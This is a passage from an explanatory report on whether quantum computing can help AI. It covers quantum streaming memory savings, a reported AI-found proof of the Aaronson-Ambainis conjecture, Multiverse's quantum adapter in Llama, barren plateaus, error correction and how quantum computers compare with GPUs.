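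Zhao and colleagues used ordinary software to calculate the exact solution that the quantum method should eventually reach, and a formula to count the qubits. They did not use a quantum computer or simulate the full quantum circuit, which would be too large for ordinary computers. They also assumed that every method had as many samples and as much time as it needed.

The reported savings compare very different things, since a logical qubit is much harder to build than a memory cell. Four orders of magnitude above 60 is 600,000 numbers. For three of the datasets, the appendix gives only a lower bound of 10,000 numbers for the streaming methods, which implies a factor of at least about 170. Both amounts are tiny for an ordinary computer, since a million 32-bit numbers fit in 4 megabytes, less than a tenth of the cache on one H100. Six orders of magnitude above 60 is 60 million numbers, or 240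 megabytes, about a two-thousandth of the memory used by the trillion-weight language model in Epoch AI's example.

### Would the saving grow with the data?

Zhao and colleagues reply that the gap widens as problems get bigger. Their formula for the number of qubits in the classification test is

2 × log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 4,

with each logarithm rounded up. Here s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of the data. Making the dataset a thousand times larger adds about 30 qubits, while a streaming method needs a thousand times as much memory. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a few hundred logical qubits could outperform even extremely large classical systems, if one ignores the running time.

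The main difficulty is running time. The quantum computer has to process every sample, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues concede that a classical computer with enough memory would need a comparable number of steps and could well finish sooner because its gates are faster.

The quantum computer may also have to go through the data many more times. To measure a quantity to within 0.0001, it needs about 1/0.0001², or 100 million, repetitions, each with fresh samples. Zhao and colleagues mention this figure as a possible overhead. In their tests, the ordinary streaming methods came close to their final accuracy within tens of passes. The table applies the qubit formula to three imaginary datasets, assuming that the most common feature appears in every item and that the quantum computer processes one sample per microsecond.

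| Items | Features | Logical qubits | Memory for a streaming method | Quantum time, 1 pass | Quantum time, 100 million passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 56 | 0.4 MB | 0.05 seconds | 58 days |
| 50 million | 100 million | 86 | 0.4 GB | 50 seconds | 160 years |
| 50 billion | 100 billion | 116 | 400 GB | 14 hours | 160,000 years |

Even in the last row, the streaming method's 400 gigabytes would fit on the rack from Epoch AI's example. The last column may be much too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues warn that their worst-case estimates are loose, because a classifier can be right without very precise measurements. Many of the rotations could also run in parallel. The researchers say that finding out how many samples the method needs would require simulating the whole circuit.

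Markidis's study supports part of their argument. He used 32 artificial DNA sequences, each a mutated copy of one of four originals, and tested whether the algorithm could match each sequence with a relative. With 8,192 samples, about half the number of short DNA fragments in the dataset, it succeeded 99% of the time, even though the oracle was still inexact.

But his circuits were far too long for current machines. For a smaller version of the task with nine qubits and 1,024 samples, the circuit had more than a million successive layers of gates, or about 1,000 per sample. Combining repeated samples reduced the number of layers to about 418,000 for one query, but only to 962,000 for eight. Better circuit design could help, but one microsecond per sample looks optimistic given these figures.

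Markidis also had to give up the memory saving. In the original method, new samples have to reach the quantum computer while it is calculating, and it must hold its state until the last sample arrives. Most current quantum computers need the complete program before they start. He therefore collected the samples on an ordinary computer and compiled them into a circuit there, so ordinary memory has to hold the circuit.

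### What this means for AI

The theorems cover linear equations, linear classifiers and principal components. Solving these problems takes very little computation compared with training or running a large language model, so eliminating that computation would hardly reduce the total used for AI. A transformer has many layers with nonlinear functions between them, and its weights are not the solution of a single system of linear equations.

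Language-model training also doesn't have the storage problem that oracle sketching avoids. The chips process text in batches without keeping it in their working memory, which mostly holds the weights and intermediate results. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes, as many as a very large model has weights. But to use the amplitudes as weights, a quantum computer would need efficient ways to train them and apply them to each token, which the theorems don't provide. Researchers who want to run part of a neural network on a quantum computer mostly train small quantum circuits instead.

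The 60-qubit figure also covers only one prediction at a time. In these tests, each further prediction requires repeating the whole procedure with new samples. The small reusable model avoids this repetition, but Zhao and colleagues left it out of the qubit count.

The method is better suited to settings where data arrives too fast to store and a simple model is enough. Zhao and colleagues mention particle colliders and sky surveys, where a small quantum computer might find a pattern within a few experimental runs. If the computer could process data as fast as the instruments produced it, slow quantum gates would matter less because the experiment would limit the overall speed.

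### Why large savings in reads require structure

Zhao and colleagues measure how much memory a computer needs, while older research concerns how often it has to read its input. Quantum computers can need exponentially fewer reads when the input has a suitable pattern. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, for example, factors large numbers by finding the period of a repeating sequence. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that savings this large are impossible on most random inputs, which almost never contain such a pattern. In November 2026, a start-up announced that AI had proved the conjecture, which had been open since 2008.

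In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) describes how it found the proof. Its research system used an unreleased Anthropic model and produced a complete proof by the third day. The proof checker Lean then confirmed every step.

The theorem itself is about polynomials. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after T queries, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits. The degree of this polynomial, the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term, is at most 2T. PSI gives a small example with four bits:

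f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The influence of a bit is the squared change in f when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02.

A classical computer can therefore estimate f well by reading x₄ alone. If x₄ is 0, f lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and averages 0.2. If x₄ is 1, f lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and averages 0.7. In both cases the average is within 0.2 of the true value of f.

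For longer inputs, the computer reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial and repeats this until the result barely depends on the remaining bits. This takes few reads only if there is always an influential bit. Otherwise the polynomial could depend slightly on each of a billion bits, and the computer would have to read a large share of them. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that this can't happen to a low-degree polynomial whose value varies noticeably. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports a proof that some bit in such a polynomial always has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the degree, however many bits there are.

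On most random inputs, a classical computer can therefore estimate the quantum computer's answer with a number of reads that grows at most as a fixed power of T. The quantum computer could still need far fewer reads. If the power were 2, it could do with 1,000 reads what takes a classical computer a million.

The theorem limits the number of reads but not the total computing time, so a classical computer might still need an enormous calculation to find the most influential bit. Aaronson rejects a widely shared claim that the proof ends the dream of quantum supremacy. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose input is periodic, or the simulation of molecules and materials. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed that an exponential saving is possible on random inputs when the task is to find a solution.

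The theorem is also compatible with the memory savings that Zhao and colleagues proved. Their hard datasets contain a hidden correlation between two functions, which a quantum computer can detect with very few queries. Two random functions are almost never correlated this way, so on random inputs a classical computer that answers "no" without reading anything is nearly always right.

Text and images aren't random either, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large quantum saving for AI. But a quantum algorithm would need structure that interference can exploit. Zhao and colleagues write that the structures behind the best-known quantum speedups rarely occur outside specialized problems such as code-breaking and simulating quantum physics.

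## Quantum circuits inside a language model

The proven quantum advantages on ordinary data are for simple models, but a quantum computer can also run one small part of a large neural network. In May 2026, researchers at Multiverse Computing did this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, and reported that the model predicted text slightly better. An ordinary computer can do the added calculation exactly and much faster. Circuits too large for ordinary computers to simulate might offer more, but they are often extremely hard to train.

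### What the adapter does

An adapter is a small set of new weights that developers add to a finished model and train while the original weights stay fixed. In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (2026), Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues added one to the attention step of Llama's seventh layer. There, the model represents each token as 4,096 numbers, called activations, and a matrix turns them into the token's attention values. Just before the activations reach this matrix, the adapter splits them into 1,024 groups of four and multiplies each group by its own 4-by-4 matrix.

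Each of these matrices is a rotation, so it mixes the four numbers but preserves the length of the list (the square root of the sum of the squares). Quantum gates have the same property, which physicists call unitarity, because the probabilities of all results must always add up to 1. To make sure that training produces only rotations, the researchers calculate each matrix with the Cayley transform,

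Q = (I − K/2)(I + K/2)⁻¹.

I is the identity matrix, and K is a matrix in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. A 4-by-4 K has six free numbers, so 1,024 of them have 6,144 trainable parameters, less than a millionth of the model's weight count.

A group of two numbers shows how this works. If the single free number in K is 1, the transform gives

Q = (0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6),

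with the two rows separated by a semicolon. It turns the activations (3, 4) into (−1.4, 4.8), and both lists have length 5.

A quantum processor can do the same with one qubit. An ordinary computer first divides the activations by 5, and the processor prepares a qubit with the amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8. The gate changes them to −0.28 and 0.96. Over many repetitions, measuring the qubit gives 0 in 7.84% of cases and 1 in the other 92.16%. The ordinary computer takes the square roots of these shares and multiplies them by 5, which gives 1.4 and 4.8.

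The minus sign is lost because an amplitude and its negative give the same probability. Aizpurua and colleagues therefore give each output the sign of the corresponding input. In a test on a smaller model, making all outputs positive instead raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 35.3 to 42.5. Using the input signs brought it back to about 35.

### Which steps ran on the quantum processor

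Ordinary computers did all the training. The Live Science headline *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer* is misleading because, as the article explains, the quantum processor only ran the finished adapter. The training data was two billion tokens of web pages, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and conversations.

An IBM processor with 156 qubits ran the quantum circuits during text generation. Each group of four activations needs two qubits, and the processor ran up to 64 separate pairs at once, so the 1,024 groups for one token took 16 batches. The processor repeated each batch 8,192 times to estimate the probabilities. Ordinary computers did everything else, including the remaining layers.

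The longest run that Aizpurua and colleagues describe took about 264 minutes for 1,328 batches, enough for 83 tokens, including the prompt, at a little over three minutes per token. The adapter's multiplications and additions total about 33,000 operations per token, which would take an H100 about 33 picoseconds at its peak speed. The whole model needs about 16 billion operations per token, so the quantum processor took over roughly two millionths of the work, and even an infinitely fast one would save no noticeable time.

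### What the 1.4% improvement measures

The adapter lowered Llama's perplexity from 8.877 to 8.752 on WikiText, a standard test made from Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next word, so that average rose from 11.27% to 11.43%.

Multiverse Computing's *Talking to a Quantum Computer* (2026) says this improvement came with the entire adapter running on the quantum processor. But Aizpurua and colleagues write that measuring perplexity on a large dataset was impractical on quantum hardware. At three minutes per token, even 100,000 tokens would take about seven months. The figure of 8.752 comes from a noiseless simulation on an ordinary computer, and simulating the processor's noise raised it to 8.759.

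The improvement may have little to do with rotations, let alone qubits. English Wikipedia made up 22% of the adapter's training data, while the unmodified Llama got no extra training. The researchers also tried the adapter in about 10 to 15 places, several of which made WikiText perplexity worse. If they used the same test to choose the best place, part of the improvement could be luck.

The quantum processor produced some better answers. Llama had said that Saturn is the only giant planet with rings, while the version with the adapter correctly chose all the giant planets. Multiverse Computing says such corrections held up when it varied the randomness of the model's answers. But a few selected questions can't show whether the model improved overall, because an adapter can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. For the smaller model, the paper counts "The liver" as a correct answer to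 a question about the largest organ, which is the skin.

### Comparison with an ordinary adapter

Aizpurua and colleagues did not test an ordinary adapter of the same size on Llama. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. Its smallest version would need 5,120 parameters in the same place, slightly fewer than the quantum adapter, so the test would have been easy to run.

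Their results for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million weights, come closer to a fair comparison. They compressed the model to 95 million weights, which raised its perplexity from 24.1 to 35.3, and then put adapters in 210 places to repair the damage. Some adapters used ordinary matrices and others used rotations with the sign rule. The paper compares the rotations with matrices of the same dimensions, which have about twice as many parameters, while the table compares adapters with similar numbers of parameters. All the results come from ordinary computers, without noise.

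| Ordinary matrices: parameters | Perplexity | Rotations with the sign rule: parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 million | 34.23 | 0.44 million | 34.38 |
| 1.01 million | 33.79 | 0.95 million | 34.01 |
| 2.02 million | 33.25 | 1.96 million | 33.50 |
| 4.04 million | 32.47 | 3.98 million | 32.88 |
| 8.09 million | 31.37 | 8.66 million | 32.14 |

The ordinary matrices do slightly better in every row. Without the sign rule, which only the quantum processor needs, rotations nearly match them. With the largest rotations and the sign rule, the model is back to about 135 million parameters, but its perplexity is 29.9, compared with 24.1 for the original model of that size.

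Developers already use such rotations without quantum hardware. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (2023) introduced adapters made of small rotations, calculated with the Cayley transform. *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the rotations directly to a layer's inputs, as the Multiverse adapter does. Its method adapted a 7-billion-weight Llama model to mathematics problems in about 15 minutes on eight H100s, compared with 12 for LoRA. The Multiverse paper cites neither work.

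Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer can simulate their two-qubit circuits and claim no computational advantage. They compare the experiment to the first quantum factoring of the number 15, which was trivial arithmetic but showed that the algorithm could run on real hardware. The comparison is reasonable as far as the hardware goes, because the experiment shows that a language model can send activations through a quantum processor and get usable numbers back. The experiment provides no evidence that the quantum processor improves the model, because the same adapter on a GPU would give the same improvement without noise.

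### Larger adapters

The researchers expect larger circuits to bring larger gains. In their noise-free calculations, a single rotation of all 4,096 activations lowers Llama's perplexity by 2.9%. The rotation would need only 12 qubits, but it has 8.4 million parameters, so a circuit for an arbitrary rotation of this size would take millions of gates. The quantum computer would have to repeat that circuit many times to estimate the 4,096 outputs. An ordinary computer can apply the same rotation with 16.8 million multiplications.

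Noise prevents this for now. Aizpurua and colleagues simulated the adapters in SmolLM2 with IBM's error rates. With three qubits per group, the number of two-qubit gates rises from 4 to 45 and perplexity reaches 1,189. With four qubits, perplexity exceeds two million, so the model's predictions are useless. Even for two qubits, the paper gives conflicting perplexities, 34.9 and 45.5. The higher one is worse than having no adapter. It comes from a simulation with only 1,024 repetitions per circuit, which might explain part of the difference.

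Better hardware would reduce the noise, but a useful circuit would also need a structure that lets a few gates do what an ordinary computer can't do without much more computation. Researchers hope to find such circuits by training them.

### How to train a quantum circuit

A variational quantum circuit has gates with adjustable angles, which play the role of weights. The quantum processor runs the circuit many times to estimate a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. An ordinary computer then changes the angles slightly to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats. For each angle, the computer needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that angle, to calculate which way to adjust it.

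Suppose each of n qubits starts as 0 and a gate rotates it by its own angle θ. The probability of measuring 0 is then cos²(θ/2). Training starts from random angles and aims to make every qubit give 0. Success can be measured by the probability that all n qubits give 0 in the same run, or by the average share of qubits that give 0. The table shows the typical size of the gradient for one angle.

| Qubits | All qubits give 0 | Average share that gives 0 |
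|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 0.00000000001 | 0.007 |

With 50 qubits and random angles, the average probability that every qubit gives 0 is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. At a million runs per second, the processor would take about 36 years to produce this result once. Until then, the runs would give almost no information about which way to adjust any angle.

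Physicists call such a flat region a barren plateau. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) gives the general form of the problem as

variance of the gradient ≤ F(n) × 2⁻ⁿ,

where F(n) grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The typical gradient therefore shrinks roughly like 2^(−n/2). Measurement noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting the gradient takes on the order of 2ⁿ runs. Measuring all qubits together is one cause. Circuits with too many layers, strong entanglement (correlations between qubits that no list of separate qubit states can describe) or noisy gates can have the same problem.

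The Multiverse adapter avoided barren plateaus because an ordinary computer calculated its gradients exactly. That works only for circuits an ordinary computer can simulate.

### Why trainable circuits may be easy to simulate

In the example, each angle affects only one qubit, which makes the average share of zeros easy to train and also lets an ordinary computer calculate it one qubit at a time. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) argues that this connection between easy training and classical calculation holds for most circuits that researchers have proved free of plateaus.

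The usual loss measures the overlap between the input state and the measurement traced back through the circuit. For n qubits, both can be written as vectors in a space with 4ⁿ dimensions. Two random vectors in a space that large are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero for nearly all settings of the circuit's angles, and changing the angles barely changes the loss. A circuit can avoid this if the part that affects the loss stays in a much smaller space, but then an ordinary computer can ignore the rest and calculate the loss in that smaller space.

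If a circuit has five layers of gates, where each gate joins two neighboring qubits in a row, and the loss depends on measuring a single qubit, then no more than ten qubits can affect the result, because each layer brings in at most one more neighbor on either side. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, so any laptop can simulate them, whether the whole circuit has 100 qubits or a million.

Cerezo and colleagues found small spaces like this in all the widely used plateau-free designs they examined. These include circuits with built-in symmetries, circuits whose angles start near zero, and quantum versions of the convolutional networks used for images. Sometimes an ordinary computer can't work out the input state without measurements from a quantum computer, but the quantum computer collects this data only once and never has to run the trainable circuit.

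The argument does not prove that every trainable circuit is easy to simulate. Cerezo and colleagues constructed an exception, though they call it highly contrived. A plateau also describes only what happens at typical angles, so training might succeed from a well-chosen starting point. Even where an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit in polynomial time, the exponent could be high enough that a quantum computer would still be usefully faster. *Quantum Machine Learning for Industrial Applications* (2026) aims for this smaller, polynomial advantage.

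*On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models* (2024) proves that some variational models can be trained and still have no efficient classical replacement. These models are built around functions that are hard for ordinary computers to evaluate. According to *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026), artificial exceptions of this kind, such as circuits that imitate Shor's factoring algorithm, have little practical use for machine learning.

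### Circuits that are easy to train but hard to sample

A more practical counterexample is Google Quantum AI's *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025), which describes circuits trained to generate strings of zeros and ones instead of estimating a single average. Each string is a random sample from a probability distribution. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient classical method can draw these samples for some circuits.

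Their circuits take an input string, and the more zeros it contains, the harder the output is to reproduce classically. An ordinary computer can efficiently work out the circuit's parameters from training data that includes outputs for many different inputs. A quantum computer is needed only to generate new strings for the hard inputs. This fits the argument of Cerezo and colleagues better than it first appears, because the training is classical. The advantage comes from the sampling, which their argument about losses doesn't cover.

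Huang and colleagues also show that avoiding plateaus is not enough for training to succeed. In a simple qubit-swapping task with no plateau, training can get stuck at any of exponentially many points where every small change makes the result worse. For circuits with few layers, they solve this by learning small overlapping pieces separately and joining them using extra qubits.

Huang and colleagues used 68 physical qubits over 12 time steps to represent a circuit of 816 qubits with few layers. As the circuits grew, the quantum model reproduced the target distribution much better than transformers and decision trees trained on the same data. The researchers say that other classical methods could probably still simulate a circuit of this size. To get past that limit, they used an exact mathematical correspondence with an earlier 67-qubit experiment, which would be equivalent to a circuit of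 34,304 qubits with few layers. They estimate that about a million samples would be enough to learn such a circuit, and that the circuit would outperform the Frontier supercomputer even if Frontier ran for 18,000 years.

The comparison favors the quantum model because the researchers generated the data with the same kind of circuit and then recovered its parameters. A transformer had to learn the distribution without this structure built in. Text and images don't come from quantum circuits, and nobody has shown that these models describe them well. The open problems Huang and colleagues list include finding suitable real data and extending the models from bits to ordinary numbers.

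### Training data from quantum computers

A quantum computer could also generate training data for an ordinary model. In September 2026, Multiverse Computing's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* announced a coding model that the company had retrained partly on text from a hybrid quantum language model. The company had replaced a sixth of the hybrid model's layers with quantum circuits, which it ran partly on the IBM processor and partly on a simulation of that processor's noise. Quasar's scores on several tests rose by 4 to 6% after retraining, but the training data had also become broader in other ways, and the company gives no separate result for the quantum-generated text.

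Tomašev and colleagues see more promise in using quantum computers to generate data about molecules and materials. Some properties of these substances are hard both to calculate on ordinary computers and to measure in the laboratory. If quantum computers could calculate enough of them accurately, ordinary AI models could learn from the results and predict the properties of similar substances. The researchers suspect this will be the first way quantum computers make a practical difference to AI.

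## The speed and arrival date of error-corrected quantum computers

Quantum computers can supply AI with useful data on molecules and materials only if they can run very long calculations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical uses such as quantum chemistry will take between a billion and a trillion operations. About one in 670 two-qubit gates fails on IBM's Nighthawk r2 processor, according to *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Error correction can lower the error rate far enough, but the machine then needs many more qubits and runs much more slowly. IBM and Google are both aiming for error-corrected computers by 2029. Even a machine larger than either company plans would do ordinary arithmetic over ten billion times more slowly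 than a GPU.

### How a logical qubit works

Ordinary error correction relies on copies. A computer can store a bit three times and take the majority value, which is wrong only if at least two copies flip. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of flipping, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 million.

Nobody can copy an unknown qubit, and measuring one destroys its superposition, so a quantum code spreads one logical qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly checks whether neighbors agree, without reading their values. Suppose three qubits should all match. If qubits 1 and 2 disagree while 2 and 3 agree, qubit 1 has probably flipped. A program called a decoder uses the pattern of check results, called the syndrome, to work out which errors most likely occurred. A full quantum code also needs a second set of checks for errors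 in the signs of the amplitudes.

The checks use imperfect gates too, so they help only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. For the surface code, the usual choice for chips with a flat grid of qubits, the threshold is around 1%. Below it, larger codes have fewer logical errors. A code's distance d is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit undetected by the checks, and a surface-code qubit takes about 2d² physical qubits. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) uses a distance of 31 for programs with about 100 million of the most demanding gates. At that distance, each logical qubit takes 1,922 physical qubits.

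### Why logical gates are slow

A surface-code computer can perform operations called Clifford gates fairly directly. But ordinary computers can efficiently simulate circuits made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum program also needs other gates, such as the T gate or the Toffoli gate. For each of these, a separate part of the machine, called a factory, has to prepare qubits in a "magic state." The usual method, distillation, turns many error-prone magic states into fewer, more accurate ones.

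Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimate how long this takes. A factory needs about 5.5 × d rounds of checks per Toffoli gate, and each round takes about a microsecond with superconducting qubits. For d = 30, that gives

30 × 5.5 × 1 microsecond ≈ 170 microseconds.

The factory occupies about 148,000 physical qubits during this time. An ordinary chip does a comparable operation with a few transistors in well under a nanosecond. By the same estimate, trapped-ion computers, which use charged atoms as qubits, would need about 17 milliseconds per Toffoli gate, although the more flexible connections between their qubits may allow more efficient error-correcting codes.

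Quantum computers could need far fewer resources to make magic states. Google has said that making them threatened to take up to 95% of a quantum computer's resources, according to EconoTimes' *Google says quantum technique cuts errors roughly 40-fold on Willow* (2026). *Bringing the magic* (Rosenfeld and Gidney, October 2026) announced that Google had demonstrated magic state cultivation, an alternative method that improves a single magic state in stages inside a small patch of qubits. *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the experiment used 54 of the 105 qubits on Google's Willow chip and reduced errors about 40-fold, to roughly one bad state in 10,000. A program using 100 million such states would still include about 10,000 bad ones, so long calculations will need better qubits or further purification.

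### Where the builders stand in late 2026

Google Quantum AI's *Roadmap to a large error-corrected quantum computer* sets out six milestones.

| Milestone | Physical qubits | Logical error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculation beyond classical computers (2019) | 54 | – |
| 2. Prototype of a logical qubit (2023) | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3. One long-lived logical qubit (2025 or later) | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
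| 4. Logical gate in a repeatable module | 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 5. Engineering scale-up | 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 6. Large error-corrected computer | 1 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

Google has reached the first two milestones on its path to an error-corrected quantum computer. In 2024 it used its Willow chip to show that a larger error-correcting code can make fewer errors. Google's *Our quantum hardware* lists a long-lived logical qubit as the next milestone. Data Center Dynamics reported that in 2021 the company planned to complete the final machine by 2029, with a thousand logical qubits, each made of a thousand physical qubits.

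IBM's main target is to build Starling, a machine with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million gates, by 2029. In June 2026, IBM committed more than $10 billion over five years, partly to build Starling, according to Brevix's *Quantum Computing Briefing* (2026). If Starling works as planned, it will fall within the neutral-atom plan's expected range for "early practical advantage," between a million and a billion operations. Examples of such uses include generating certified random numbers and simulating some specific quantum systems. Broad use in chemistry would take at least ten times as many operations.

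Quantinuum's largest trapped-ion computer has 98 physical qubits. In September 2026, *Game On* (Swayne, 2026) described a Quantinuum experiment with up to 55 qubits. In the experiment, a referee prepares a superposition of half of all possible bit strings of a given length, and the player has to name a string from the other half. A classical player can only measure the state, which reveals one string to avoid. A quantum player can rearrange the amplitudes so that a measurement gives a string from the other half. The quantum player's advantage is proven and grows exponentially with the length of the strings. But it depends on receiving a quantum state from the referee, so it is weak evidence of an advantage on problems that start from ordinary data.

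Neutral-atom computers hold uncharged atoms in place with laser light. They are slower than superconducting chips, but they can connect distant qubits. Tomašev and colleagues explain that this connectivity makes them suitable for error-correcting codes that need fewer physical qubits per logical qubit than the surface code. According to the neutral-atom plan, recent random-circuit experiments used only a few thousand operations, and chemistry would need calculations at least several hundred thousand times longer.

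### IBM's 2026 advantage experiments

On July 30, 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that they had demonstrated quantum advantage with 70 logical qubits. They ran a partly random circuit and sampled its output. The researchers started with a circuit of Clifford gates, whose accuracy they could measure, and added 468 T gates to make it hard to simulate. They used extra qubits to check for errors and discarded every run that failed a check. They placed the T gates where the gates would not disturb the checks, so they could estimate the full circuit's accuracy from that of the Clifford circuit.

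These logical qubits differ from the ones in the roadmaps. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) points out that the code detects errors but does not correct them. The processor ran the circuit about 3.5 million times and kept 2,051 results, or one in 1,700. Longer circuits would contain more errors, so almost no runs of a long enough circuit would pass the checks.

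Two weeks after the announcement, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) reported that conventional GPUs could match IBM's processor. The circuit's 70 qubits formed a line and interacted only with their neighbors. A straightforward simulation would follow 2⁷⁰ amplitudes forward in time. Manabe, Gu and Pan instead started at one end of the line and moved from qubit to qubit, covering all time steps at once. Each pair of neighbors interacts in only 35 of the 70 layers, so the largest table has 2³⁵ entries and fits on eight H100s. With 256 H100s, they calculated the probabilities of all of IBM's published results in 37 minutes. They estimate that generating samples of the same quality would take about 11 minutes, compared with 16 minutes on IBM's processor.

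IBM then joined the ends of the line into a ring, which blocks this shortcut. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Manabe, Gu and Pan, describes the new version. It has 64 qubits in the ring, 12 more for the checks, and 314 T gates, and it produced 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes. The fidelity, which measures how closely the final state matches the intended one on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.349. Manabe and colleagues judge that simulating the ring is infeasible with their method, and Martiel and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the simulation time.

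IBM announced two related experiments. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026) used 51 and 74 qubits to simulate magnets under repeated pulses. On the 51-qubit system, the quantum results agreed with simulations on ordinary computers for about 11 pulses, after which the ordinary simulations became unreliable. A Quantinuum machine gave matching values at selected points. *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (2026) studied how strongly a small change affects a quantum system that runs forward and then backward in time. PostQuantum notes that the second experiment's results agreed under five noise conditions but have no guaranteed error limit.

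Sedrakyan and colleagues, at the start-up BlueQubit, ran fully random circuits on 78 qubits of IBM's Nighthawk r2 processor through IBM's cloud service. It produced a million samples in 22 seconds. They estimate that the supercomputer Frontier would need about 1,200 years, even if it could store the 2.4 trillion terabytes required. The fidelity was only 0.00018, so roughly one run in 5,500 was free of errors. The researchers inferred this fidelity from related circuits, because nobody can check the full circuit directly. The 1,200-year estimate applies only to samples of the same fidelity, and a method that needs less computation might match the benchmark score without reproducing the circuit.

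Past estimates of quantum computers' speed advantage have often fallen quickly. In 2019 Google said a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a task its quantum processor did in 200 seconds. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) cites a later simulation on a Chinese supercomputer that took 304 seconds, though it produced its samples under somewhat different conditions. Hagar (2026), in *The NISQ Trap*, argues that, with one exception, every major demonstration on machines without error correction was challenged by classical methods within 18 months. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, argues that quantum advantage is real and that the experiments are becoming harder to reproduce classically, but says none of them is useful for anything except demonstrating the advantage.

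### How quantum computers compare with GPUs

Hoefler and colleagues imagine a quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits, each able to take part in a gate every 10 microseconds. With the surface code, it would need about 19 million physical qubits, 19 times the number in Google's final milestone. They compare this machine with a single Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020.

| | A100 | Future quantum computer | Ratio |
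|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point operations per second | 195 trillion | 10,500 | 19 billion |
| 32-bit integer operations per second | 9.75 trillion | 830 | 12 billion |
| Single-bit logic operations per second | 4,992 trillion | 235,000 | 21 billion |
| Bits read or written per second | 10 trillion | 1 billion | 10,000 |

The first row shows where the slowness comes from. Multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers mostly means multiplying their 10-bit main parts. A quantum circuit for this takes 200 sequential steps, which last 2 milliseconds in total. The circuit occupies 50 logical qubits, and the factories that supply its magic states take up as much space as about 424 more. The machine therefore has room for only 21 multipliers, which together do 10,500 multiplications per second.

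The last row matters as much for AI. The trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's example takes up 4 trillion bits. The quantum computer would take 67 minutes to read them once, while the GPU rack takes 0.87 milliseconds.

Starling would be much smaller than this machine. If each multiplication took 200 of its 100 million gates, it could do 500,000 multiplications in a full run. An H100 does that many in about a nanosecond. Nobody would use a quantum computer this way, but the comparison shows how many operations a quantum algorithm has to save to compete with a classical one. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report from a US government workshop, concludes that quantum operations are unlikely to become faster than classical ones, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer of them.

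### When a quadratic speedup breaks even

Many proposed uses of quantum computers in search, optimization and machine learning offer a quadratic speedup. If the quantum computer needs N steps, an ordinary one needs N². With a more general exponent k, and with q quantum steps and c classical steps per second, the running times are

N/q and Nᵏ/c.

They are equal when

N = (c/q)^(1/(k − 1)).

With a quadratic speedup, a quantum computer needs N steps for a problem that takes an ordinary computer N². Suppose the quantum computer does 100,000 steps per second and an ordinary chip does 10¹⁵, about the H100's rate for 16-bit arithmetic. They finish at the same time when N is 10¹⁵/10⁵ = 10¹⁰. At that size, both need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and the chip finishes smaller problems first. Against a million chips, the break-even N rises to 10¹⁶ and the break-even time to 10¹¹ seconds, or about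 3,200 years.

| Speedup | Classical steps | Break-even against one chip | Break-even against a million chips |
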